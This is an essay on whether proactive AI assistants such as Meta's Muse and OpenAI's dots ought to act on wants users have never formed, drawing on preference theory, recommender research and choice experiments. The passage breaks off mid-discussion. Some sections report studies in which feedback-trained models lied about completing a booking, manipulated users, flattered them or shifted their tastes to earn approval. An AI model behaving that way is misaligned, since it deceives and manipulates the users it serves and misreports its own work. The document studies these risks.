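# Should an AI assistant act on wants its user has never formed?

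## What it means to act on a want nobody has formed

A proactive assistant is an AI program that does things for its user without waiting for an instruction each time. It reads what the user lets it read, such as email and a calendar, works out what might help, and then either offers to do it or does it. Meta launched one, called Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which are agents in its chatbot ChatGPT, and on 2 December extended them from its more expensive plans to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

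Both companies present this initiative as a selling point. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), goes further, saying that people feel the value of dots when finished work arrives before they have thought of asking for it.

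An assistant that acts before it is asked may be acting on a want the user already has or on one she has never formed. A user with toothache wants a dentist, whether or not she has said so. A user who has never thought about pottery does not want a pottery class, though she might love one. If an assistant books her the class anyway, it may be doing her a kindness she could not have requested, and it may also be creating the desire that it then satisfies.

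### What Muse and dots do

Meta's Muse reads its user's email, remembers preferences between sessions and keeps working after the user closes the app (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI's dots work across whatever apps the user connects, with more than 4,000 available, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, according to *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026).

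Most of the suggestions are mundane. Muse can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list, and one of Meta's publicity images shows a message noting that Halloween is near and offering to order costumes. In OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, or spots a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that on 28 October the company began a trial in which dots send Pro subscribers in the United States unprompted texts with updates that may be relevant.

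Some actions need the user's approval. Meta put a separate system, Sentinel, between Muse and the internet. It lets low-risk tasks through and requests approval before anything consequential. Dots also request approval before sensitive actions. When a dot buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI added in November, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and confirms with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI aims to give the agents more control eventually, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

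Designers can choose how strict to make such rules, but the rules govern only the act itself, not the assistant's earlier decision about what to show the user. Someone who approves the Halloween costumes with a fingerprint scan has agreed to buy them, but the scan doesn't establish whether she would have wanted costumes if no message had appeared.

The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler thinks that initiative will decide whether AI assistants last. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) argues that many people who open an assistant have no idea what to do with it, and that being free to ask for anything can make this worse, because some people then ask for nothing. An assistant that acts first gets them started. Siegler also warns that too many suggestions will annoy people, and that suggestions that reveal too much knowledge about them will seem creepy. If Siegler's diagnosis is right,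 assistants will take the initiative most with the users who have the fewest definite wants to guide it.

### Desires, preferences and the evidence for them

A desire, or in everyday language a want, is an attitude towards one thing, such as tea or moving to the coast. A preference is a comparison, such as liking tea better than coffee. People often desire things they cannot have together, such as a quiet evening and a party, and their preference determines which one they choose. The distinction matters for an assistant because a forecast that the user would love pottery is only about a desire. Booking pottery for Thursday at seven requires a preference, since she has to like pottery better than whatever she would otherwise do then.

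A person can want something without thinking about it. A sleeping parent, for example, still wants the children to be safe. A person can also want something she has never mentioned, so her not asking for it is weak evidence that she does not want it.

Evidence about preferences takes two main forms. A *stated preference* is what a person reports when asked. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from a choice. This second idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. In the simplest version, if a person chooses *x* from a set of options *M*, the observer infers that she ranks *x* at least as high as everything else in *M*. Both kinds of evidence have familiar faults. Answering commits people to nothing, and they shade their answers. Choices reflect habit and ignorance as well as taste, so a shopper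 who buys the expensive cable may just have missed the cheap one on the shelf below.

When nobody has formed a want, the difficulty starts before any preference is stated or revealed. A stated preference requires a question, and a revealed preference requires a set of options. If pottery was never in the set *M*, choosing *x* from *M* doesn't show how the person ranks pottery. Someone who has spent every Thursday at home for ten years has not turned pottery down by doing so. An assistant that assumes she likes it goes beyond anything she has said or chosen, and is predicting what she would become like.

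Researchers call an AI system *aligned* with someone, roughly, when it acts as that person wants or intends. An assistant serving one user doesn't have to weigh many people's wants against each other, but it still needs to know which facts about that user to follow. If she asks for the cheapest flight, it may involve eleven hours in a transit lounge. That flight fits the words of her request but probably not what she meant, and it could be good for her to stay at home and rest instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared handing work to a dot with handing it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The comparison fits the flight well enough, since a good chief of staff knows what the boss is trying to do and fills in the rest, but it fits pottery badly because there the user isn't trying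 to do anything the assistant could help with.

Defining alignment as giving people what they want has a further problem. An assistant can satisfy a person's wants by finding what she wants or by leading her to want what it has found. She gets what she wants in both cases, so we can't distinguish the two by counting satisfied wants.

### Five kinds of want

An *unspoken want* is one that a person already has but has not voiced. If a traveller who always sits on the aisle asks for a flight and forgets to mention the seat, an assistant that books an aisle seat is acting on a want the traveller already had. It is harder to tell whether the want already existed with a feature that OpenAI began testing in October in its coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI, the program may suggest the user's next message after each reply, and the user can press Tab to accept it. Sometimes the user was about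 to type that message, and sometimes she accepts it because it seems sensible when she reads it. Afterwards, she may be unable to tell which happened.

An *implied want* follows from goals that the person already has, together with facts that they may not know. For example, the user with the internet bill has long wanted not to overpay but has not noticed the increase, and she will want a better deal once she hears of it. Implied wants are harder to identify when the goal is broad. A user who says she would like to get fitter does not necessarily want to give up beer on Fridays, because other changes would also help and the beer serves other goals of hers. If everything that served a broad goal counted, every pleasant activity would be an implied want, since everybody wants to enjoy life. The term is useful only if it is limited to wants that learning the facts would be enough to produce,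 which excludes those that would also require the person to develop a new taste.

An *unformed want* is one that a person does not have but would form after a fair encounter with its object. For example, a man waiting for his daughter one evening hears a choir rehearsing, stays to listen, and asks to join the next week. Before that evening, he had no wish to sing and no goal that singing would have served. Olives are a borderline case. Many people dislike their first olive but like them by the tenth. Whether they had an unformed want for olives from the start depends on whether a fair encounter can include ten olives or only one.

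A *latent preference* is any preference that someone ascribes to a person who has not expressed it, so the term covers all of these cases. The word "latent" can mislead because it suggests that the preference already exists. That is true of the aisle seat, but in the choir case there was only a tendency to form a want under certain conditions.

Other terms describe where a want came from. An *induced want* exists because someone acted to bring it about, whether or not the person is better off for it. For example, a woman who needs a climbing partner takes her brother to a climbing wall, hoping he will get hooked, and he does. If he had instead asked her what was on at the weekend, and taken up climbing because it was somewhere in the middle of the nine things she listed, most people would hesitate to say she induced the want. He would not have started without her list, but she was answering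 his question and wasn't trying to get him to climb. An assistant that orders such a list by what it hopes the user will take up is closer to the sister who took her brother to the wall.

A *manufactured want* is an induced want that comes from pressure, repetition, concealment or the like, and that a fair encounter would not have produced. For example, a visitor to a hotel website suddenly wants a room because the site falsely lists it as the last one left. A song on the radio is a less clear case. A listener finds it irritating at first but grows fond of it after hearing it forty times in a month. The fondness came from repetition, which suggests it was manufactured. But people come to like a good deal of music by hearing it again, and a single hearing may be too short to count as a fair encounter.

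The same want can fall under different terms at different times. If the assistant is right about pottery, the user has an unformed want before the class and an induced want after it. So calling a want "induced" doesn't criticize it. Parents who read to their children in the hope that they will become readers are inducing wants too. "Manufactured" is a criticism, and whether it applies depends on what a fair encounter would have produced.

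### Why a fair encounter is hard to pin down

In a fair encounter, roughly, the person experiences the thing as it is, has true information about what it costs and involves, is under no pressure and can walk away. These conditions rule out tricks such as falsely claiming that only one hotel room is left. Even when they are met, somebody has to choose the time, the teacher and the opening words, and those choices affect how people react.

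A pottery studio might run two classes for beginners. In one, the teacher centres the clay on the wheel for each pupil, and everyone takes home a bowl. In the other, pupils spend two hours learning to centre the clay themselves, and most take home nothing. Both are honest introductions, and the second is arguably truer to the craft. The same user might leave the first class eager to enrol and the second resolved never to touch clay again, so it is unclear whether she had an unformed want for pottery.

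Whether she would want to continue with pottery after a fair encounter with it depends on how one reads "would". On a strict reading, she must be likely to want to continue after every fair encounter. Hardly any taste would pass that test, since one dull evening can put almost anyone off almost anything. On a lax reading, a single fair encounter that would probably win her over is enough, and nearly every taste would pass, because someone with enough ingenuity could devise such an encounter for almost any activity. Averaging over all fair encounters would avoid both extremes, but it requires weights, and the idea of fairness doesn't determine how much the class with the bowls should count against the class without them.

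Suppose there are ten fair ways to introduce a user to pottery, and she would take it up after four of them. Under the strict reading she has no unformed want, under the lax reading she has one, and averaging the ten with equal weights gives 40 per cent. The forecast "you would love pottery" leaves all of this out. An assistant can also pick one of the four instead of drawing from the ten at random. Each introduction is fair by itself, but choosing among them biases the result, and the better the assistant knows its user, the more it can bias it.

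Existing products can already introduce a shopper to the same item in different ways. According to OpenAI, shoppers in ChatGPT have been able since 1 October to upload a selfie and see an item of clothing on themselves. A shopper might learn more from such a picture than from a photograph of the same coat on a hanger, but might also find it more seductive, so it is not obvious which picture is the neutral one.

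Silence isn't neutral either. If an assistant never mentions pottery, the user may fill her free evenings with whatever else she hears about first, which may well be something advertised to her. It is also unclear when to check whether the assistant's forecast was right. She might be enthusiastic at the end of the class, indifferent a month later, and devoted after a year of practice. By then, the practice has changed her tastes, so she is not quite the same person the assistant made its forecast about.

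The idea of what a user would want after a fair encounter is still meaningful without a perfectly neutral way to introduce the thing. We can know that a hotel description with a false room count is worse than one with the true count, even if neither is perfectly neutral. We can also compare results across different introductions. A forecast that the user would want something depends mostly on the user if it holds for nine out of ten honest introductions, and mostly on the staging if it holds only for a single, carefully staged one. So "would want it after a fair encounter" is best treated as a matter of degree, and anyone who relies on it should be ready to say which encounters they mean.

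### Three cases

The *refund case* comes from OpenAI's list of examples. A user bought a television a few weeks ago. Her assistant notices that it is now on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund claim, which it will send once she approves. Her want is implied. She does not know that the price has fallen, but she would like to have the $300 and needs no new taste to care about it. The assistant could still be wrong, perhaps because the shop belongs to a friend and she would be embarrassed to claim. But she already has that preference, so she can check the claim against it and say no when asked for approval.

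In the *pottery case*, an invented example, the user has never thought about pottery. The assistant predicts from other things it knows about her that she would love it, and books her a trial class on Thursday evening. The class is free, so money does not complicate the question, and she has given the assistant general permission to make bookings. Finding and booking classes is an ordinary task for an assistant, and is among those in LifeVal, OpenAI's test of how well its agents handle everyday jobs, as Forlini noted. If the prediction is right, the case differs from an ordinary booking because her want is unformed, and the class would serve none of her goals except the very broad ones that any pleasant evening would serve.

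Asking her first would also be less conclusive here than with the refund, where she can compare the proposal with what she already wants. If the assistant asks whether she wants to do pottery, she may truthfully say no because she has no such want, even if the prediction that she would love it is correct. If she says yes, the question may only have made her curious.

The *paid pottery case* has the same user, prediction and class, but the studio pays a fee for the booking, and the assistant has spent weeks including pottery in what it shows the user. Her morning summary included a potter's video, a recipe came with a photograph of a hand-thrown bowl, and a list of local events began with the studio's open evening. When the booking appears in her calendar, she is already curious, perhaps even keen. This case is also invented and does not describe Muse. Meta says that Muse carries no advertising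 and that the company keeps users' conversations away from its advertising systems, although Constantin pointed out that for now this is a policy and not a property of the system.

Two separate things have changed. The fee gives whoever runs the assistant a reason to favour pottery over, say, printmaking, and the weeks of exposure change the user. Either could happen without the other. A studio might pay for a booking that followed no campaign, and an assistant with nothing to gain might run the whole campaign because the forecast was so promising.

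If the prediction was right from the beginning, a fair encounter would have produced the same want. By these definitions, the want is then induced but not manufactured, however underhand the method, and anyone who objects to what the assistant did has to find fault with something other than the want itself. The campaign also makes the prediction harder to test. Slight interest in a potter's video would have supported the prediction before the campaign, but after weeks of such videos it may show only that they worked.

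The user could end up pleased in all of these cases, whether she is $300 better off or has a shelf of lopsided bowls and a place on the spring course. She might thank the assistant in the same words each time. Which of these acts serve her, and how could we tell?

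## How assistants predict wants and what their records cannot show

An assistant can predict that a user would love pottery from what people like her enjoy, what she has chosen before, or what it has gathered about her from her email and screen. The prediction is usually a numerical estimate of how likely she is to accept or like something. Developers can check that estimate against what she does next, but it is much harder to check whether the want came from her or from the offer.

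### Similar people and past choices

*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's tastes from those of people who resemble her. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most cells are blank. The program finds rows that agree with hers wherever both have entries, and uses them to fill in her blanks. Suppose 50 people share her liking for baking, folk music and linocuts. If 30 of them have taken a pottery class and 21 of those enjoyed it, a crude forecast gives her a 70 per cent chance of enjoying one too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a version for language models that represents each user as a point in a many-dimensional space, with similar preferences placing users close together.

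This method can suggest things the user has never thought of, since it doesn't require her to have shown any interest in clay. Its weakness is that it relies on the thirty people who took a class. They went because they wanted to or because somebody talked them into it, and the twenty who stayed away might have enjoyed it less. Because she resembles all fifty, the experience of those who went may not predict hers.

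*Preference learning* infers what the user values from her own choices. The programmer assumes a rule that connects what a person values to what she picks. In a common version, every item has a list of features *x*, the user has a list of weights *u*, and the item's value to her is *u·x*, the sum of each feature times its weight. The probability that she picks an item is proportional to e^(β*u·x*), where β expresses how reliably she picks what she values most. If a concert is worth 2 to her, a quiz night is worth 1, and β is 1, she picks the concert 73 per cent of the time when choosing between the two. The program adjusts *u* until the rule makes her actual picks likely.

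In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a rule of this kind and let the weights change over time. Their neural network estimated what simulated users would value next from the lists of items they had seen and the items they had picked. It did almost as well as a method that was given the exact rule for how the simulated preferences changed. Nobody knows the true rule for real people. And if a user has never had a choice involving clay, the program has no data from which to estimate a weight for clay, so it has to use features such as "evening class" and "working with the hands".

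### A running picture of one user

A language model can work from much messier material. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns screenshots, notifications and emails into plain sentences about the user. One module writes the sentences and scores each for confidence and for how quickly it will go out of date. Another finds related earlier sentences, and a third revises them in light of the new ones. From a wedding invitation on the screen, the program writes "User is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence and guesses, with a confidence of 0.4, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

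An assistant called Gumbo uses these sentences to decide what to suggest. For each new sentence, a language model proposes five suggestions and estimates the probability *P* that the user would value each one. It also estimates the benefit *B* of a good suggestion, the harm *F* of a useless interruption and the loss *M* from missing a chance to help. Gumbo makes a suggestion if the expected value of interrupting, *PB* − (1 − *P*)*F*, is greater than that of staying silent, −*PM*. This is true when *P* is greater than *F*/(*B* + *F* + *M*). If *B* is 6, *F* is 3 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 0.3, so Gumbo may suggest a pottery class even when it estimates that the user probably wouldn't value it. Any estimate of *M* is close to guesswork when the want is unformed, because someone who never hears of the class doesn't feel that she has missed anything.

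Shaikh and colleagues first tested the sentences on email. Eighteen people fed in their last 200 messages and judged 76 per cent of a sample of the resulting sentences correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Five people then ran Gumbo on their computers for five days, one of silent observation and four with suggestions. They judged 79 per cent of the sentences correct and rated a quarter of the suggestions strong or excellent. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out.

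Those accuracy figures cover claims people could check against what they already knew about themselves, such as whether they travel often or dislike a certain newsletter. Nobody can check "would love pottery" that way. Some suggestions came closer to the pottery case. One participant watched video game streams, and Gumbo inferred from the pauses and replays which character the participant liked, then found other streamers who played it. The participant went on to watch them. This was a real success, but the participant already liked the character, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have found those streamers anyway.

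The program also mistook a phishing email for evidence of one participant's interests, and it gave that result fairly high confidence. A similar mistake could happen in the paid pottery case. The assistant put the potter's videos into the morning summary, so they would appear on the user's screen, and a program that learns from her screen could count them as signs that she likes pottery.

A detailed picture of somebody can also go out of date. In an experiment with 360 people, reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), the assistant drew on its earlier exchanges with some users and wrote them a letter of suspension, although their current instruction was to cancel. Three quarters of these users sent the letter, including 11 who still reported afterwards that they wanted to cancel. In a record of completed tasks alone, these cases would have looked like successes.

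### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and then answers questions as that person would. In early work, one team built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins matched people's answers on a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Another team reported 88 per cent accuracy on questions it had held back.

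The relevant test for unformed wants is how well twins predict a person's responses to unfamiliar things. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. Many of the studies used material that neither the people nor the model had seen before. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and the likelihood of applying for a job. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833 for accuracy, because it is off by one sixth of the range.

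| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what details such as age, income and politics had provided. They improved the correlation more, which measures how well the model predicts who will score higher than whom. An assistant with such a model might be slightly better than chance at telling which users are more likely to take up pottery, but still be badly wrong about how much any one of them would enjoy it. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which would make predictions least accurate for people with unusual tastes.

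Peng and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4.1, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro improved on them. In this study, greater general ability didn't make models better at predicting individuals, though stronger models released since may do better. The twins may also perform better on familiar tests than on new ones. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one.

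Other teams have tried to make twins cheaper to build. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built them from a long-running German household survey and reached accuracy similar to that of twins built from purpose-made interviews, which suggests that a company could use the customer data it already has. The survey did not test the choices between brands and products that marketers care about. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes twins made from customers' product reviews. The twins choose repeatedly between imaginary products, and a statistical analysis of their choices estimates how much each feature is worth to the customer. This method suits new combinations of familiar features, such as a lighter vacuum cleaner with a smaller battery, but it suits pottery less well because she would discover some of what she likes about pottery only by working with clay.

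### What an acceptance leaves out

Even when a forecast comes true, the log doesn't show what the user would have done with a different offer or none. Let Y0 be 1 if a person takes the class when nobody offers it, and 0 if she doesn't. Define Y1 the same way for a plain offer, meaning one honest message that is easy to decline, and Y2 for a pressing offer, with reminders, a countdown and a list of friends who have joined. Every user has all three values, but the log shows only one of them, because on any given occasion she gets no offer, a plain one or a pressing one.

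If she accepts after a pressing offer, we know that Y2 is 1. The log entry is the same whether she already had the want and would have signed up without any offer, needed only the plain message, or gave in to the countdown.

Comparing groups recovers some of the missing information. Suppose a company picks 200 users at random, sends a random half of them a plain offer of a class, and sends the other half nothing. Forty people in the first group accept, and five in the second find the class and sign up by themselves. The uplift is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Since chance decided who got the offer, the offer is the best explanation for the gap. With groups of this size, the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so the offer clearly mattered.

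Uplift is a difference between averages, so some of the people the offer persuaded may be offset by others who would have signed up unprompted but were annoyed by the message and stayed away. At most five in a hundred can have been put off this way, since only five would have signed up unprompted. The offer therefore persuaded between 35 and 40 people in a hundred to sign up, but the company can't tell from these figures which of the forty who accepted they were.

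The uplift also doesn't show what kind of want these users had. Suppose the company runs the experiment in two towns and gets 40 and 5 in both. In the first town, no user has seen anything about pottery beforehand, and most honest introductions would have won over the same 35 people. In the second, both groups have had potters' videos in their morning summaries for a month, and without the videos a fair encounter would have won over hardly anyone. The uplift is the same, although the company met unformed wants in the first town and mostly manufactured ones in the second. A refund offer could produce an even higher uplift without creating a taste, because nearly everyone who learns of $300 they can claim will want it and few would have noticed it by themselves.

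### Comparisons that narrow it down

The company could add a third group that receives the pressing offer, give everyone who signs up a week to cancel, and count how many people book again six months later without a reminder. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Out of 100 people | No offer | Plain offer | Pressing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Still signed up after a week | 5 | 34 | 38 |
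| Book again after six months | 3 | 20 | 21 |

Pressure brings in 20 extra people at first, but the extra falls to four after the cooling-off week and one after six months, so most of the increase seems to have come from pressure that wore off. The plain offer leaves 17 more regular potters than no offer, which is better evidence that some users had an unformed want. That evidence would be stronger still if the company tried different honest introductions and found about the same number each time.

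None of this is decisive. A want that appears only under pressure is not always manufactured, since a shy person might need three reminders to walk into a room of strangers and then be glad of it for years. A want that lasts did not necessarily begin fairly, as with the song that a listener grew fond of after hearing it forty times. Somebody who drops out may simply have moved house. The groups also need to be much larger, because with 100 people in each, chance alone could move the one-point difference in the last row by about eleven points either way.

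Large platforms can run such experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed randomly chosen users more titles of a certain kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of the rest. Each of the eight groups had about a million people, enough to measure what a recommendation adds to viewing on average. That average doesn't show the effect of offering one woman a pottery class. Her assistant can't test this by sending her both kinds of offer and also sending none, and once she has been to the class she can't go back to never having tried it.

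Refusals are ambiguous too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting, and cites surveys in which users describe choosing content strategically. Such a user might turn down a suggestion to try pottery because she suspects she would love it and already has enough hobbies.

### Why training for acceptance changes users

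Companies use acceptances to train assistants as well as to assess them. A program rewarded for each acceptance can increase its reward by finding better things for the user, or by changing the user so that she accepts more of what is easy to find.

Suppose a user loves printmaking and accepts three in ten of the events her assistant suggests. If she loved pottery instead, she would accept eight in ten, because the studio down the road has classes every evening. Changing her taste to pottery takes five suggestions, all of which she declines. Over *n* suggestions, serving her current taste yields 0.3*n* acceptances, and changing it yields 0.8(*n* − 5). The totals are equal at eight suggestions, and after that changing her taste yields more. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the number of acceptances, so an assistant can learn to change her taste without anyone planning it.

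Carroll and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated recommender system in 2022. Their users began with similar preferences, which gradually shifted towards whatever seemed likely to bring more enjoyment. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared recommenders that optimised only for the next choice with others trained for engagement over a longer period. They scored each recommender by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they had started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper treats as a rough stand-in for natural change.

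| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender pleased users most by the standards they ended up with, but its choices had slightly negative value by the standards they began with. It had moved users into one corner of the space. The penalty prevented most of that but lost some engagement. Because the penalty used the same two measures that the table reports, the high scores in its row show that the training worked, but not whether those are the right measures. A good music teacher would also score badly on them. The simulation was designed so that a long-run recommender could gain by shifting users, so it demonstrates a mechanism but can't show how common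 the problem is in real products.

### Which preferences should the program satisfy?

The obvious fix is to reward the program for satisfying the right preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, tried to identify them. They started from the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker, in which an agent takes actions, the world moves from state to state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. They then let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same step differently at different times, and there may be no course of action that is best by all of those scores.

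In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score seeing them at −100, but once he believed them, he would score each further exposure at +100. An assistant that adds up Bob's scores as they come in gets −100, +100 and +100 over three steps, for a total of +100, so it converts him. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he gets.

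In all, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives.

| Objective | How it judges | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the preferences she has at each moment | It pays to move her towards preferences that score higher |
| Final | By the preferences she ends up with | Any influence is fine if she approves in the end |
| Initial | By the preferences she had at the start | It can lock her in, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
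| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often little is left but doing nothing |
| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | It still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
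| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and serving it can still change her |
| Unambiguously desirable | By every set of preferences she could come to have; each must rate the AI's conduct at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

The refund is a success by almost any of these objectives, because practically every version of the user would like her $300. The objectives differ on pottery. Judged by her final preferences, the free class is a success if she comes to love it, but so is the paid campaign, since she ends up just as keen. Her initial preferences count against the class if she would rather have spent Thursday at home. In that case the strictest objective would also rule out the booking, though it would allow the booking if she had nothing better to do and didn't mind either way.

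A program can't avoid this problem simply by planning less far ahead. The 2024 paper proves, for a simple class of cases, that a program that sums a user's current scores will change her once its horizon is long enough, provided that changing her leads to a higher long-run average score than leaving her alone. In the printmaking example, any horizon of more than eight suggestions is long enough. A shorter horizon removes that incentive but not the incentive to use clickbait, which raises scores immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

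The mathematics doesn't determine the right objective either. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with violin practice, which a child resents at first and later treasures, the numbers can stay the same while most people's verdict reverses. Which of a person's successive selves has the better claim is a philosophical question. In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. That baseline is the same as Y0, and logs don't record it either.

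### Training on approval in chatbots

Later work has moved from abstract models to chatbots that learn from their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and admitting this led to bad ratings. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to make the user doubt whether to travel at all, which made the user easier to please. In a therapy-like setting where only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage harm only with them, which an average over all users would barely show. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler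 manipulation in others.

Training on feedback from real users has had milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at Meta trained partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them. Its tone became bubblier, and under stronger optimisation the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because affectionate goodbyes attract hearts. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the weight on hearts rose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks that a reward it had added, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably contributed. Users in the trial had liked the new version, but OpenAI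 withdrew it within days of release.

These cases show that approval changed the assistant, but neither company measured whether users came to want different things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring this. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions out of keeping with their own values. These conversations received more thumbs-up than usual. Signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as expressions of regret, appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and those received fewer thumbs-up than usual. But people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so, and by the time they regret it, their rating may already be in the training data.

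The clearest field evidence of a lasting effect comes from a randomised experiment on a recommender system, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A platform ran a temporary campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their changed behaviour, and users' feeds and engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. The study attributes this to the recommender's learning and not just to persuasion, so part of what lasted was a change in what people saw. The paper also points out that a platform could use such interventions deliberately to discover latent preferences. A company could show pottery to a few randomly chosen users and learn who likes it. Unless it kept that trial out of its training data, though, the recommender would treat the results as ordinary evidence of taste and start showing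 pottery to everyone who resembled the users who liked it.

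## Experiments in which asking or choosing creates the preference

An assistant that forecasts a want assumes that the user already has it, or is at least disposed to form it. Psychologists and economists have tested similar assumptions since the early 1970s, usually by asking people about one preference in two ways and comparing the answers. When the answers differ, many researchers conclude that people are stating a *constructed preference*, one they form while answering or choosing instead of retrieving from memory.

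The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described an early example in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They paired a bet that had a good chance of a small prize with one that had a small chance of a large prize. An 80 per cent chance of $5 and a 10 per cent chance of $40 would make such a pair. When people chose between the two bets, many took the safer one. When they put a price on each bet, many of the same people priced the riskier one higher. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a fault in the experiments and tried to remove the effect in 1979, using real money among other precautions, but the reversals remained. If an assistant asked a user what she would pay for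 each of two classes and booked the one she priced higher, she might have chosen the other if asked to pick between them.

### Prices that follow a random number

An *anchor* is a number or question that pulls a person's later valuation towards it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether anchors can change what people will pay for ordinary goods. They showed six products to 55 MBA students. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a dollar price (34 became $34) and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The student then stated the most they would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

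| Product | Average maximum price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average maximum price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Highly rated wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

Students with high numbers would pay about three times as much as students with low ones, although the digits had nothing to do with the products. Both groups still valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the average one, as did more than 95 per cent of the students individually. They seemed to know which product they valued more, but not how much either was worth to them.

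Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. Say a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. Something other than her taste must then decide whether she would buy the average wine at $25. If she says yes, that answer becomes a precedent. The better wine must be worth more than $25 to her, and her later answers are consistent with that. An observer who saw only the later answers would think they came from stable tastes.

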